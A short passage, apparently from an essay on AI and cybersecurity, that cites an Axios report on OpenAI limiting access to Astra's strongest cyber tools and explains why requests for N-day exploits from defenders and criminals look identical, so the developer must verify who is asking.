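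The same restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will prevent some legitimate security work. This is hard to avoid with N-day exploitation. An administrator checking whether a patch is urgent and a criminal hoping to attack before others install it can both give the model the same public code change and ask for an exploit. The developer can't tell them apart from the request alone, so it has to check who is asking.
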